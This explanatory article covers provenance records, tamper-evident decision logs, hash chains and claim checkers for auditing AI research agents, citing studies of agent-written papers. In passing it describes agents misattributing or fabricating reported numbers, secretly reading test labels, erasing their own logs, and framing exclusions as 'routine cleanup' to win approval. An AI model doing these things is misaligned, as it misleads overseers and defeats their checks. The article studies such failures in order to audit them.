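A record of the software environment should also list the operating system, the programming language and every library, with their versions. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 biomedical notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) for which researchers could install the listed software. Only 1,203 ran without errors, and 879, or about 8%, reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

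A *container* goes further and packages the software itself so that it can run on another computer. Alnasir warns that a container is still not enough to reproduce a project that uses AI. It does not identify the training data, the model's weights (its learned numbers), the random seed or the decisions made during the run.

Hosted models are the hardest part to identify exactly. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers can hash the weights, but a provider usually exposes only a name and may change the model behind it. The code example for PROV-AGENT, for instance, identifies its model only as "gpt-4o". Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with Biomni Lab, a hosted research platform that does not name its model and may use different ones for different prompts. They also forgot to record the versions of another rival, Claude Science, and of their own application.

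A laboratory that depends on a hosted model should save the most specific model identifier the provider returns, the date, the settings, and every prompt and response. It could also give the model the same few dozen test questions at the start and end of a project. A large shift in the answers would suggest the model had changed, though a small one could be due to chance. A local model avoids these problems, but Brueckner and colleagues caution that very small local models cannot yet handle tasks that require using several tools in sequence.

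### Deciding how much to record

More detailed records let readers answer more questions, but they take more computing time and effort to make. If the photograph project records its overnight search as one activity, the graph links forty settings to one result file and cannot show which setting produced the best score. Recording the run for each setting as a separate activity would fix this. Recording every arithmetic operation would add a lot of data that few readers could use. A sensible level of detail is the finest one at which a choice could change the conclusion.

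Recording provenance sometimes means recording the origin of a single number. In one of Penkov and Shen's tests, the thickness of a coating was measured using two rectangles drawn on a map of the surface. The result ranged from 230 to 770 nanometers depending on where the rectangles were placed. The file and software version were the same in every case, so recording only those would not have explained the difference.

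Their redesigned notebook stores the source file, the software version and any such selection with each number. It can then extract the number again and report any change. Language-model agents used it to record two studies containing 46 numbers in total, and this check found no changes. That is weak evidence, because the check ran the same software on the same files in new notebooks. More convincingly, a separate program closely reproduced 44 of the numbers from the raw files without using the laboratory's extraction software. Its values for the other two were within 4% and 10% of the recorded ones.

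Builders also have to decide which facts the system should capture automatically and which a person or agent should declare. Agents in Penkov and Shen's earlier studies named their source files, but only in ordinary text that a database query could not follow. One automated process attached 397 files to the notebook but entered no numbers in its table of values. The redesigned notebook gave agents a specific field for the source and instructions to use it.

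Automatic capture is more reliable for facts that a computer can observe, such as which file a program opened, but it cannot record that a technician dropped a sample or why a scientist excluded it. K-Dense BYOK therefore keeps both kinds of information. It labels a link between a step and a file "observed" if the application detected the change, "inferred" if another step might have caused it, and "declared" if the only source is the model's output. A declared link never becomes an observed one. An auditor can use these labels to decide which links to check first.

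The storage needed depends mostly on how a system handles repeated files. If each of forty training runs saves its own copy of a five-gigabyte dataset, the copies take up 200 gigabytes. If the system instead stores the dataset once and each run refers to it by its hash, the total is about five gigabytes. But a hash cannot restore a deleted file, so the laboratory still needs one good copy.

K-Dense BYOK also limits what it records. It does not hash files larger than 512 megabytes, and it shortens any tool instructions longer than four kilobytes. It marks each omission, but raw datasets and long analysis scripts could easily exceed these limits. A laboratory using the application should therefore hash its large datasets separately before the agent starts, and save every script as a file.

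### Packaging a project with RO-Crate

A provenance record is of little use to a colleague who receives only the figure. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes the *research object*, a package that keeps data, software, workflows and results together with their context. RO-Crate is a format for such packages. It describes their contents in JSON-LD, a text format for linked data that people and programs can read, using the shared web vocabulary schema.org. An extension, Workflow Run RO-Crate, packages the provenance of a particular run with its inputs, outputs and code. Alnasir notes that several workflow systems support it.

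*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) applies RO-Crate to sessions with an AI research assistant. Each session becomes one compressed archive that contains the conversation, the execution records, the saved versions of files and an RO-Crate description. The archive also has a manifest that lists what was included and what was left out, so a colleague can tell whether the laboratory withheld a missing patient file or lost it. The RO-Crate description includes only links that the captured evidence supports.

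The contents of the exported package matter more to a colleague than the records inside the original application. In a July 2026 test run by the company that makes K-Dense BYOK, Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research prompts to K-Dense BYOK, Claude Science and Biomni Lab. All 20 of K-Dense BYOK's output folders included a record of the software environment, but none of the other platforms' folders did. According to Anthropic, Claude Science keeps such a record inside the application, so the comparison shows only that the record was missing from the exported files. K-Dense BYOK's agent wrote its environment records itself, because the application's automatic log does not yet capture library versions or random seeds.

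### Missing steps and bad experiments

A provenance graph can look complete even when it has gaps. PROV-AGENT's decorators cover only the tools that a developer has marked. If the agent downloads a new dataset with an ordinary command, or the scientist corrects a number in a spreadsheet, the graph omits that step. K-Dense BYOK monitors the whole project folder, but it can miss very fast commands and changes that preserve a file's size and modification time. It does not yet record the provenance of jobs on remote computers. If one of its helper agents hands work to another, the main record misses that too.

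Builders can find some of these gaps by checking the hash of every file an activity used. The file should match either the output of an earlier activity or a source that someone declared at the start. The edited spreadsheet would match neither. This check would not reveal that the agent had secretly opened the test labels before choosing its settings, because reading a file leaves its contents unchanged.

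Gaps also appear where one system hands work to another. An instrument, a database and an agent may each keep a good record, but none of these records may cover the whole project. *ProvCards* (Auge, Holitschke and Klettke, 2026) proposes that each system write small, separate records, or cards, for the entities, activities and agents it observes. Each card has its own identifier and refers to related cards, so a program can later assemble them into a graph. This works only if the systems use compatible identifiers for the same thing and don't contradict each other, and the paper leaves such conflicts for others to resolve. Hashes could help match identical files, but they wouldn't help with a physical sample that two laboratories have labeled differently.

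A complete provenance graph may still describe a bad experiment. The leaking script in the photograph project could have a correct hash, a recorded author and a link to every file it read or wrote. Once someone found the leak, the reverse query would at least list every result the laboratory had to redo.

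## Keeping decision logs that outsiders can audit

A provenance graph can show that a figure in the photograph project came from only 30 of the 31 finished runs, but not why the agent left one out or whether anyone agreed. According to *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), the archives of scientific instruments also keep each action and its outcome but not the judgment between them, and nobody can reliably recover that judgment later. The system therefore has to record decisions as they happen.

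### What an entry contains

The table shows a complete entry for the excluded run. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision number | D-0147 |
| Proposed by | Research agent, version 2.3, March 9, 02:14 |
| Proposal | Exclude run 17 from the accuracy comparison |
| Options considered | Exclude the run; keep it; repeat it with the same settings and seed |
| Evidence consulted | Training log of run 17, showing that the disk filled up while the program was saving the classifier; accuracy scores of all 31 finished runs |
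| Reason given | The saved classifier is probably incomplete |
| Approval or rejection | Lena Ortiz rejected the exclusion and approved a repeat of run 17, March 9, 08:32 |
| Action taken | Job 88213 repeated run 17 with the same code, settings and seed |
| Result | Accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 64.3% the first time |
| Later correction | D-0163, March 12: the full disk had also damaged run 22, so the agent repeated that run too |

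The proposal, the approval and the action need separate fields because they may differ. For example, an agent might propose excluding a poor result after seeing all the scores, but then repeat the run instead. If the log showed only the repeated run, a reader wouldn't know about the proposal.

These events happen hours or days apart, so the system should write a new record for each event under the same decision number rather than keep editing one record. A program can then assemble the records into the table above. Rejected proposals and failed actions need records too. *Beyond FAIR Data* recommends logging every action on an instrument, not only those that produce a successful file.

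*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar format for agents in general. Its eight fields cover the proposed action, the automatic rules that checked it, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources consulted, the code versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The format leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, logging it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

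Their format also has no field for the options the agent rejected. A research log needs one, because readers can't tell that the agent picked a conveniently easy dataset unless they see the alternatives. The short reason in the example is only the agent's own account of its choice.

### Why a list of calls is not enough

Many builders already collect some of this information through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardizes how software reports its activity. Each operation, such as a model call, produces a record called a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for the fields in these spans.

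| Operation | Standard fields, where available | Fields that the user must turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Running an agent | Agent name and version, model, settings, token counts | Instructions, messages and outputs |
| Calling a tool | Tool name, call identifier, type of any error | Arguments and result |
| Retrieving documents | Data source, type of any error | Search query and documents found |

The fields in the last column are off by default because they can be large or sensitive. With them off, the photograph project's log would show forty calls to the training tool but not the settings used in any of them. A research laboratory should turn these fields on or save the same content elsewhere.

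Even a full set of spans can leave out the decision. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the OTel GenAI conventions suit a developer looking for bugs, but have no field for a person's approval or the action it covered. They also have no standard field for rejected options. A builder can add decision records that list the identifiers of the relevant spans, so an auditor can trace a decision to the calls behind it.

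The conventions may still change. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that they were marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. A laboratory should therefore save the version it used along with its logs.

### Who writes the log

An agent that can edit its own log could erase the record of a mistake, perhaps accidentally while tidying a folder. A separate process should write the log, using an account the agent cannot access and *append-only* storage, where the process can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent can submit its proposals to this process, but the approval system should record approvals, and the job scheduler or instrument controller should record what ran.

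Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show why decision logs matter. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. To make the claim testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each recipient and attachment beforehand, and a separate authorization server records the approval. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log is lost, so nobody can tell whether it complied.

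In a laboratory, a scientist's approval could similarly identify the exact analysis plan by its hash. If the agent then changed the plan, the approval would no longer match and the agent would have to ask again. A matching hash would not show whether the scientist had read or understood the plan.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An administrator may still be able to rewrite append-only storage. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by computing each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

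h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A toy function shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from a hash of 1.

Suppose three entries record that the agent planned 40 runs, that 9 crashed, and that the agent proposed excluding 1. Someone later changes the 9 to a 3 to make the agent look more reliable.

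| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs planned | 40 | 47 | 40 | 47 |
| 2. Runs crashed | 9 | 38 | 3 | 32 |
| 3. Exclusions proposed | 1 | 67 | 1 | 25 |

An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 32, but the log still contains 38. If the culprit replaces the 38 as well, the third hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every later hash, which changes the final hash from 67 to 25. Anyone who kept a copy of the 67 can detect this.

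The toy function is easy to fool, since changing the 9 to 109 would leave every hash the same. SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness.

A hash chain doesn't reveal that someone has removed entries from the end, because the remaining entries still fit together. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a screen-sharing assistant, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Someone with full control of the database could also rebuild the entire chain, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that only a copy of the latest hash kept outside the database would expose this. The laboratory should regularly send that hash and the number of entries to someone outside the project.

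### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

A *Merkle tree* lets a journal reviewer check one entry without receiving the rest of the log, which could contain patient data. To build one for 1,024 entries, a program hashes each entry, then combines neighboring hashes in pairs to get 512 hashes, then 256, and so on. After ten rounds, one hash remains, called the *root*.

To show that the first entry belongs to the tree, the laboratory gives the reviewer that entry and ten hashes. The first is the hash of entry 2, the next covers entries 3 and 4, the next entries 5 to 8, and so on until the last, which covers entries 513 to 1,024. The reviewer hashes the first entry, combines the result with the ten hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the root. With SHA-256, the ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and doubling the number of entries adds one hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier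 work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

The reviewer also has to know that the laboratory didn't build a new tree the day before the review. The laboratory can send the root, but not the log, to a timestamping service, which attaches the time and signs both. The signature shows that the root existed by that time. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, uses the RFC 3161 standard for this, and notes that timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption of integrity in the European Union.

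A timestamp is especially useful for a research plan. If the photograph project's plan names an accuracy measure and the laboratory timestamps the plan before the first training run, the timestamp shows that the plan was written before anyone saw the results. But a laboratory could timestamp five plans with different measures and later show only the one that worked. Keeping all plans in one numbered log makes this much harder to hide.

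Bindschaedler and colleagues also consider publishing the root on a public blockchain. They find this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a service they all trust. For internal audits, a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten is enough. A laboratory and a journal can usually agree on a timestamping service, so they will rarely need a blockchain.

These protections add little time or storage. In tests that used mostly simulated agent activity, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as expected from the mathematics. This result applies only to changes made after the system wrote an entry.

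### False and missing entries

Hashes and timestamps prove that a record has not changed since the system wrote and timestamped it, but not that the record was true or complete. A false entry still gets a valid hash, and an action that nobody logged leaves no break in the hash chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not guarantee that every event reaches their recorder. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only be true of actions that reach its log.

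To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao recommends comparing the two in both directions. In the photograph project, a job in the scheduler's list with no entry in the agent's log is an omission, and a run in the log with no job in the list may be a fabrication. Neither record would show a run on a computer outside the scheduler's control.

How often the laboratory timestamps its log also matters. If it timestamps the log only at midnight, someone who takes over the computer at 5 p.m. can rewrite that day's entries before the next timestamp.

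### An autonomous X-ray experiment

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept complete logs while a team of agents ran a real instrument. In three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours, the agents used a synchrotron (a source of very bright X-rays) at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how nanoparticles were arranged in thin films.

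One scientist supervised the experiment by typing instructions. An agent called the Team Lead turned them into tasks for four specialist agents. The Operator ran the beamline, the Analyst processed the X-ray images, the GP agent set up a statistical model for choosing where to measure next, and the Writer produced live reports and plots. The agents all ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. Established scientific software controlled the instruments and did the calculations, and the agents wrote code to connect and configure it.

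Afterward, an audit agent read all 4,794 messages and identified ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. It linked each decision to earlier ideas and evidence, and each correction to the participant who introduced the error. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the three sessions.

| Share of | Scientist | Team Lead | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
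| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Decisions about someone else's idea | 51–55% | 35–44% | 5–10% |
| Errors introduced | 5–6% | 45–61% | 28–40% |
| Errors caught first | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, but when someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, it was the scientist more than half the time. The scientist's ideas were also more likely to lead to a change in the code. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, so the agents did not simply find and fix their own mistakes.

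In one case, the team set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimeters, and the Team Lead confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05-millimeter grid. The GP agent found that the program wasn't applying the setting and fixed it. A log of the configuration alone would have looked correct, so the result field of a decision entry should come from the measured positions.

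The scientist made mistakes too, such as giving the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The Team Lead caught both. In the second session, the Team Lead had a smaller working memory, and the software had to condense its conversation history 21 times. The specialists caught a larger share of errors in that session, often by correcting the Team Lead's claims about the specialists' own programs.

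These percentages depend on how a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, interpreted the conversations, with two or three separate checks on each item. Two OpenAI models then confirmed 79–87% of the correction and decision chains they reviewed. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 decision chains. Among the decision chains that both OpenAI models accepted, 37–46% of decisions still drew on someone else's input, compared with 42–52% in the full sample.

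For 10–15% of decisions, the audit also found no link to any earlier idea or evidence. Some of these decisions may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down. If agents and scientists filled in a decision entry when they made each decision, auditors would have less to guess.

The study covers one scientist, one beamline and one agent platform, so another team could divide the work very differently. It also counts only errors that someone noticed, so it doesn't show what proportion of all errors the team caught. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the whole audit because Luthra and colleagues published only a cleaned excerpt from the second session. The full audit data are available on request, subject to the facility's security policy.

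### Where human approval belongs

The audit identified 1,633 decisions in the three sessions, or roughly one every two minutes. A scientist who had to approve all of them would have had little time to think about the experiment and would probably have started approving them without reading. The Operator even asked for permission to change a sample's name slightly.

*AutoResearch AI* places current research agents at a level of autonomy where AI does much of the work, but people decide which lines of work continue and whether to accept the results. The X-ray experiment only partly fits this description, since agents made 62–69% of the decisions. Still, the scientist set the objectives and often caught problems that required scientific judgment, such as measurements drifting toward the wrong type of particle arrangement.

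Luthra and colleagues suggest accepting low-risk decisions automatically and requiring human approval for judgment calls and actions that affect safety. They did not compare different approval rules, so the suggestion is reasonable but untested. The example below shows one way to apply it.

| Type of decision | Approval |
|---|---|
| Redraw a plot or repeat a crashed job | None, but the system logs it |
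| Choose the next measurement | The agent decides within an area and time limit that a person has approved |
| Change the objective or accuracy measure, or exclude data | A scientist approves beforehand, after seeing the alternatives |
| Use up a rare sample or open confidential files | A named person approves that exact action |
| Move a motor beyond its safe range | Nobody can approve it, and the controller blocks the command |

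The safeguard in the last row does not depend on anyone paying attention. At the X-ray beamline, motor limits were the main protection against unsafe movement, and the scientist could also disconnect the agents at any time.

The log should keep the approval request exactly as the scientist saw it. If the agent described an exclusion as "routine cleanup", an auditor needs to know that before treating the approval as evidence of careful review.

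### Confidential data and long logs

A full trace may contain patient records, unpublished ideas or passwords. For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and outputs separately, with their own access controls, and putting only a reference in the log. A decision log can do the same and add a hash of the confidential material. The system should hash short values together with a random secret. Otherwise, someone could find a patient's birth date by hashing every possible date until one matched.

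People should see only the log entries their role requires. Scientists on the project can read most entries, while an outside auditor may need only a few. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor who receives three keys can read only those three events. This protection depends on the laboratory's cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it. Someone outside the project should administer the storage, since a project leader may have a reason to change the log.

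Deleting old entries would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the encrypted contents after a set period while keeping the hashes and the outcome of each decision. It also logs the erasure. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead lets laboratories either delete entries but keep the Merkle proofs, or openly state a date before which nobody can verify the log.

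Either way, an auditor could still confirm that Ortiz rejected an exclusion on March 9 but not examine the evidence she saw. Unless privacy rules require earlier deletion, a laboratory should keep the contents at least as long as the study's data, even if the law allows a shorter period.

The X-ray team's messages came to about 6.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which take up only about 26 megabytes. But at 250 words a minute, a person would need around 330 hours to read them, more than six times the length of the experiment.

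Separate fields make such a log much easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched by field for actions that a safety rule had checked, every result was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from an ordinary text search. An auditor could start with every entry that records a decision to exclude data or change a measure, then read only the messages linked to those entries.

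## Linking reported results to the runs behind them

An auditor who reads the decision to repeat run 17 still has to check whether the paper reports the new accuracy (71.9%) or the old one (64.3%). Both come from real runs and would look plausible in a table. A provenance graph may show only that the table came from a results file containing both. Checking a reported number therefore requires a link from the specific statement in the paper to the specific field in the file.

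### Storing each claim as an object

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, by Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory (2026), proposes a format for linking claims to their evidence. Research agents would store each claim as a separate object with its own identifier, as they would a dataset or a figure. An evidence link records which field the system read, what value it found and how it compared that value with the claim. A verifier then adds a verification record with a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review". The record includes the verifier's version, and a later verifier can record a different verdict without overwriting the earlier one.

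The format starts from the questions an auditor would ask:

| Audit question | Records needed | Fault the answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this result come from? | The earlier artifacts and the step that produced the result | The result descends from a failed run |
| What supports this claim? | The claim and its evidence links | The paper cites a table that contradicts the sentence |
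| Who or what accepted it? | The verdict, the verifier and its threshold or rubric | Acceptance depended on one unreliable verifier |
| How did people steer the project? | Each instruction and the step that applied it | The agent later overwrote a scientist's correction |
| What did the agent discard? | Rejected results and changes to the selected set | Failed replications disappeared from the record |

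A reader can already answer most of these questions from a good provenance graph and decision log. The second row is the main addition, because PROV has no relation for "supports".

They don't expect many groups to adopt the whole format soon, so they propose five minimum requirements:

1. Give every important artifact its own identifier, including each final claim, table and figure.
2. Record each step that turns one artifact into another, with its inputs, its outputs and the agent or tool responsible.
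3. Attach each evaluation to the artifact it judged, rather than to the run as a whole.
4. Store the claims in a report as objects and link them to their evidence, down to the exact value where possible.
5. Keep human instructions, rejected candidates and selection decisions in the log.

### Finding a false gain of 4.2 points

In their main example, a draft reports that a new method raises accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. Suppose the log gives accuracies of 70.4% for the old method and 73.5% for the new one, a gain of 3.1 points. (These figures are invented.) The system would create six records:

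| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Experiment log | Identifier, hash and location of the results table |
| Draft | Identifier and hash of the text |
| Extraction step | The program that took the claim from the draft, and its version |
| Claim | "Accuracy rises by 4.2 points", with a link to the two rows in the log |
| Checking step | The program that compared the claim with the log |
| Verdict | Unsupported: the claim gives 4.2, the log gives 3.1 |

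A reviewer can then search for every claim in the final draft that failed its check. The search returns this claim with both values and links to the draft and the log. Without these records, she might have to find the sentence in one of several hundred model responses and the path to the log in another.

If the agent corrects a claim that failed its check, the system stores the correction as a new claim and keeps the old one, marked as failed. Every claim in the final report must have an evidence link, a failed check or an "unsupported" label, so the agent cannot avoid the check by leaving out the evidence.

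The number 3.1 doesn't appear in the log, because it is the difference between two accuracies. The evidence link therefore has to record the subtraction as well as the two log rows containing those accuracies. Many numbers in a paper's abstract are also differences or averages.

Yin and colleagues have not tested the Argonne proposal on a working agent. They suggest giving reviewers agent-written papers with and without the records, then comparing how quickly the reviewers find unsupported claims. They also leave open how finely a system should divide a project into artifacts, which will probably differ between fields.

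Even a working version could miss an important error, because the numeric check compares the claim with whatever evidence the system has linked to it. If the agent links the claim to the wrong run but copies that run's gain correctly, the two values will agree and the claim will pass.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Errors of this kind appear to be common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown*, comparing each number with the files the agent had left behind.

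| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

Excluding the last group, 53 of 211 numbers lacked support, and 47 of those 53 had a wrong source. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the agent's files but belong to something else.

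One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents in this benchmark typically fail by *misattribution* (reporting a real value as support for something it does not support) rather than *fabrication* (reporting a result that never existed). The timer example is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, because an agent's files may contain many thousands of numbers, and an invented 1.57 could match one of them by accident. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88%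 of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files, so many fabricated numbers would probably have received the "wrong source" label too.

Most of the 47 numbers matched a related quantity, such as the same measure for another method, and only a few matched an unrelated line such as a timer. This is the better evidence for misattribution, so misattribution is probably common, although four in five may be too high. The "not found" label doesn't prove fabrication either, because an agent may calculate a number while writing and never save it, or take it from another paper.

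The labels seem fairly reliable. A second team member labeled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed on 94%. That figure includes four labels that the first person had corrected to follow the written rules.

An independent list of runs can expose reported experiments that never happened, but not mix-ups between real results. A program can make mix-ups less likely by inserting each number into the paper directly from a result file. In the photograph project, the draft would refer to the accuracy field of the repeated run 17, and the program would fill in 71.9%. The agent could no longer mistype the figure, though it could still refer to the wrong run.

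### How the checker tests a number

The simplest automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported value. In the two labeled samples, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether a matching value describes the right thing. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, and works in five steps:

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also saves the surrounding words or, for a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
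2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels and file names. It ignores drafts, notes and code, because an agent can write a number there without running an experiment.
3. It finds the entries that round to the reported value, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749. It leaves out bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match the words attached to each entry, and keeps the highest score.
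5. It repeats the search with *decoys*, nearby values that the paper did not report, to see whether they score just as well.

The score in the fourth step is:

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the reported number, and E is the set attached to the entry. The numerator is the number of words they share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words across both. Suppose the sentence has nine such words, the entry has eleven, and four appear in both. Together they have 16 different words, so the score is 4 ÷ (4 × 3), or 0.33. The checker requires at least 0.12. An entry with 17 words, only one of which appeared in the sentence, would score 1 ÷ (5 × 3), or 0.07, and fail.

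The decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. For an accuracy of 71.9%, they range from 70.9% to 72.9%. The checker certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten decoys. Suppose the photograph project's log lists 31 accuracies between 70% and 73%, all with the same label. Almost any figure in that range would match an entry with the right label, so finding 71.9% would prove very little. The decoys would score as well as the reported number, so the checker would not certify it.

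One of the real papers reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold. The human labels matched the checker's decisions in both cases.

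### What the checker catches and misses

The checker certified 85 of the 211 real claims, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable according to the human labels. The researchers had finalized the checker's rules before labeling any numbers. On papers they had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

Most of this precision comes from comparing words. Without that step, 77% of the accepted numbers were traceable. The decoys did not raise the 92% further, but with them the checker accepted only 1.3% of deliberately altered values, down from 18.9%. They are therefore most useful against an invented number that happens to match a plausible entry.

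Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labeling instructions, the words around each number and the three best-matching entries. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to adjust any method.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value alone | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
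| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 both accept | 51 | 1 |

The language model recognized nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted real values from the wrong place more often than the checker did. Across all 211 claims, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. When the model classified a number as traceable but the checker did not certify it, the model was right 80% of the time. A laboratory could accept the numbers that pass both checks and use the model's answers on the rest to decide what a person should examine first.

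The checker's main weakness is its low *coverage*, the share of all reported numbers that it certifies, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate at 23%. Uncertified numbers are not necessarily false. An estimated 57% of them were traceable in the final test, and 72% in the earlier sample. If a paper contains 100 numbers and the checker certifies 23, about 44 of the other 77 would be traceable at the lower rate. A reviewer who rejected all 77 would therefore reject those 44 along with the 33 untraceable ones.

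The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but its score fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. In six, the decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a wrong entry scored highest. Clearer labels in the result files would prevent some of these misses. The checker requires papers to be written in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in the physical sciences, and results to be in text files.

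### Comparing agents by their traceable numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark, which together contain 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from four papers, partly because very large result files stopped the checker from finishing on some submissions.

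The researchers attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, rather than to how easily the checker can read each agent's files. Their evidence is that the checker certified about half the traceable numbers in the labeled sample for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. But they deliberately drew around 40% of that sample from numbers the checker had certified, which could make the agents look alike even if the checker worked much better on some agents' files. Part of the gap may therefore reflect clearer file labels.

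Claude Opus 5.5 is the most puzzling case. The benchmark's judge gave its papers high integrity scores, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers, even though 99% of the values appeared somewhere in its files. The judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, and these mainly covered the headline results, so the agent may have reported those carefully and its other numbers less so. However, of the 14 uncertified numbers the researchers read, some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. More of this agent's papers would need to be labeled by hand to tell how much of the low rate comes from careless reporting and how much from the checker missing traceable numbers.

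### A linked claim can still be wrong

A correct evidence link only shows where a claim came from. Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset and an open-ended question. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or a notebook containing the code and its results. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers.

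The scientists checked each type of statement differently. For a data analysis, they wrote their own code and tried to reproduce the finding, though the exact numbers did not have to match. They compared statements about the literature with published research. For an interpretation, they assumed the results were correct and judged whether the conclusion followed. The published percentages imply the counts in this table:

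| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

About one statement in five was wrong or unsupported, even though each had a citation. One report described a very strong negative correlation between a measure of certain fats in mouse brains and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The evaluator found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the correct values, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. A checker that compared the report with the notebook would have missed the mistake because it was in the analysis itself.

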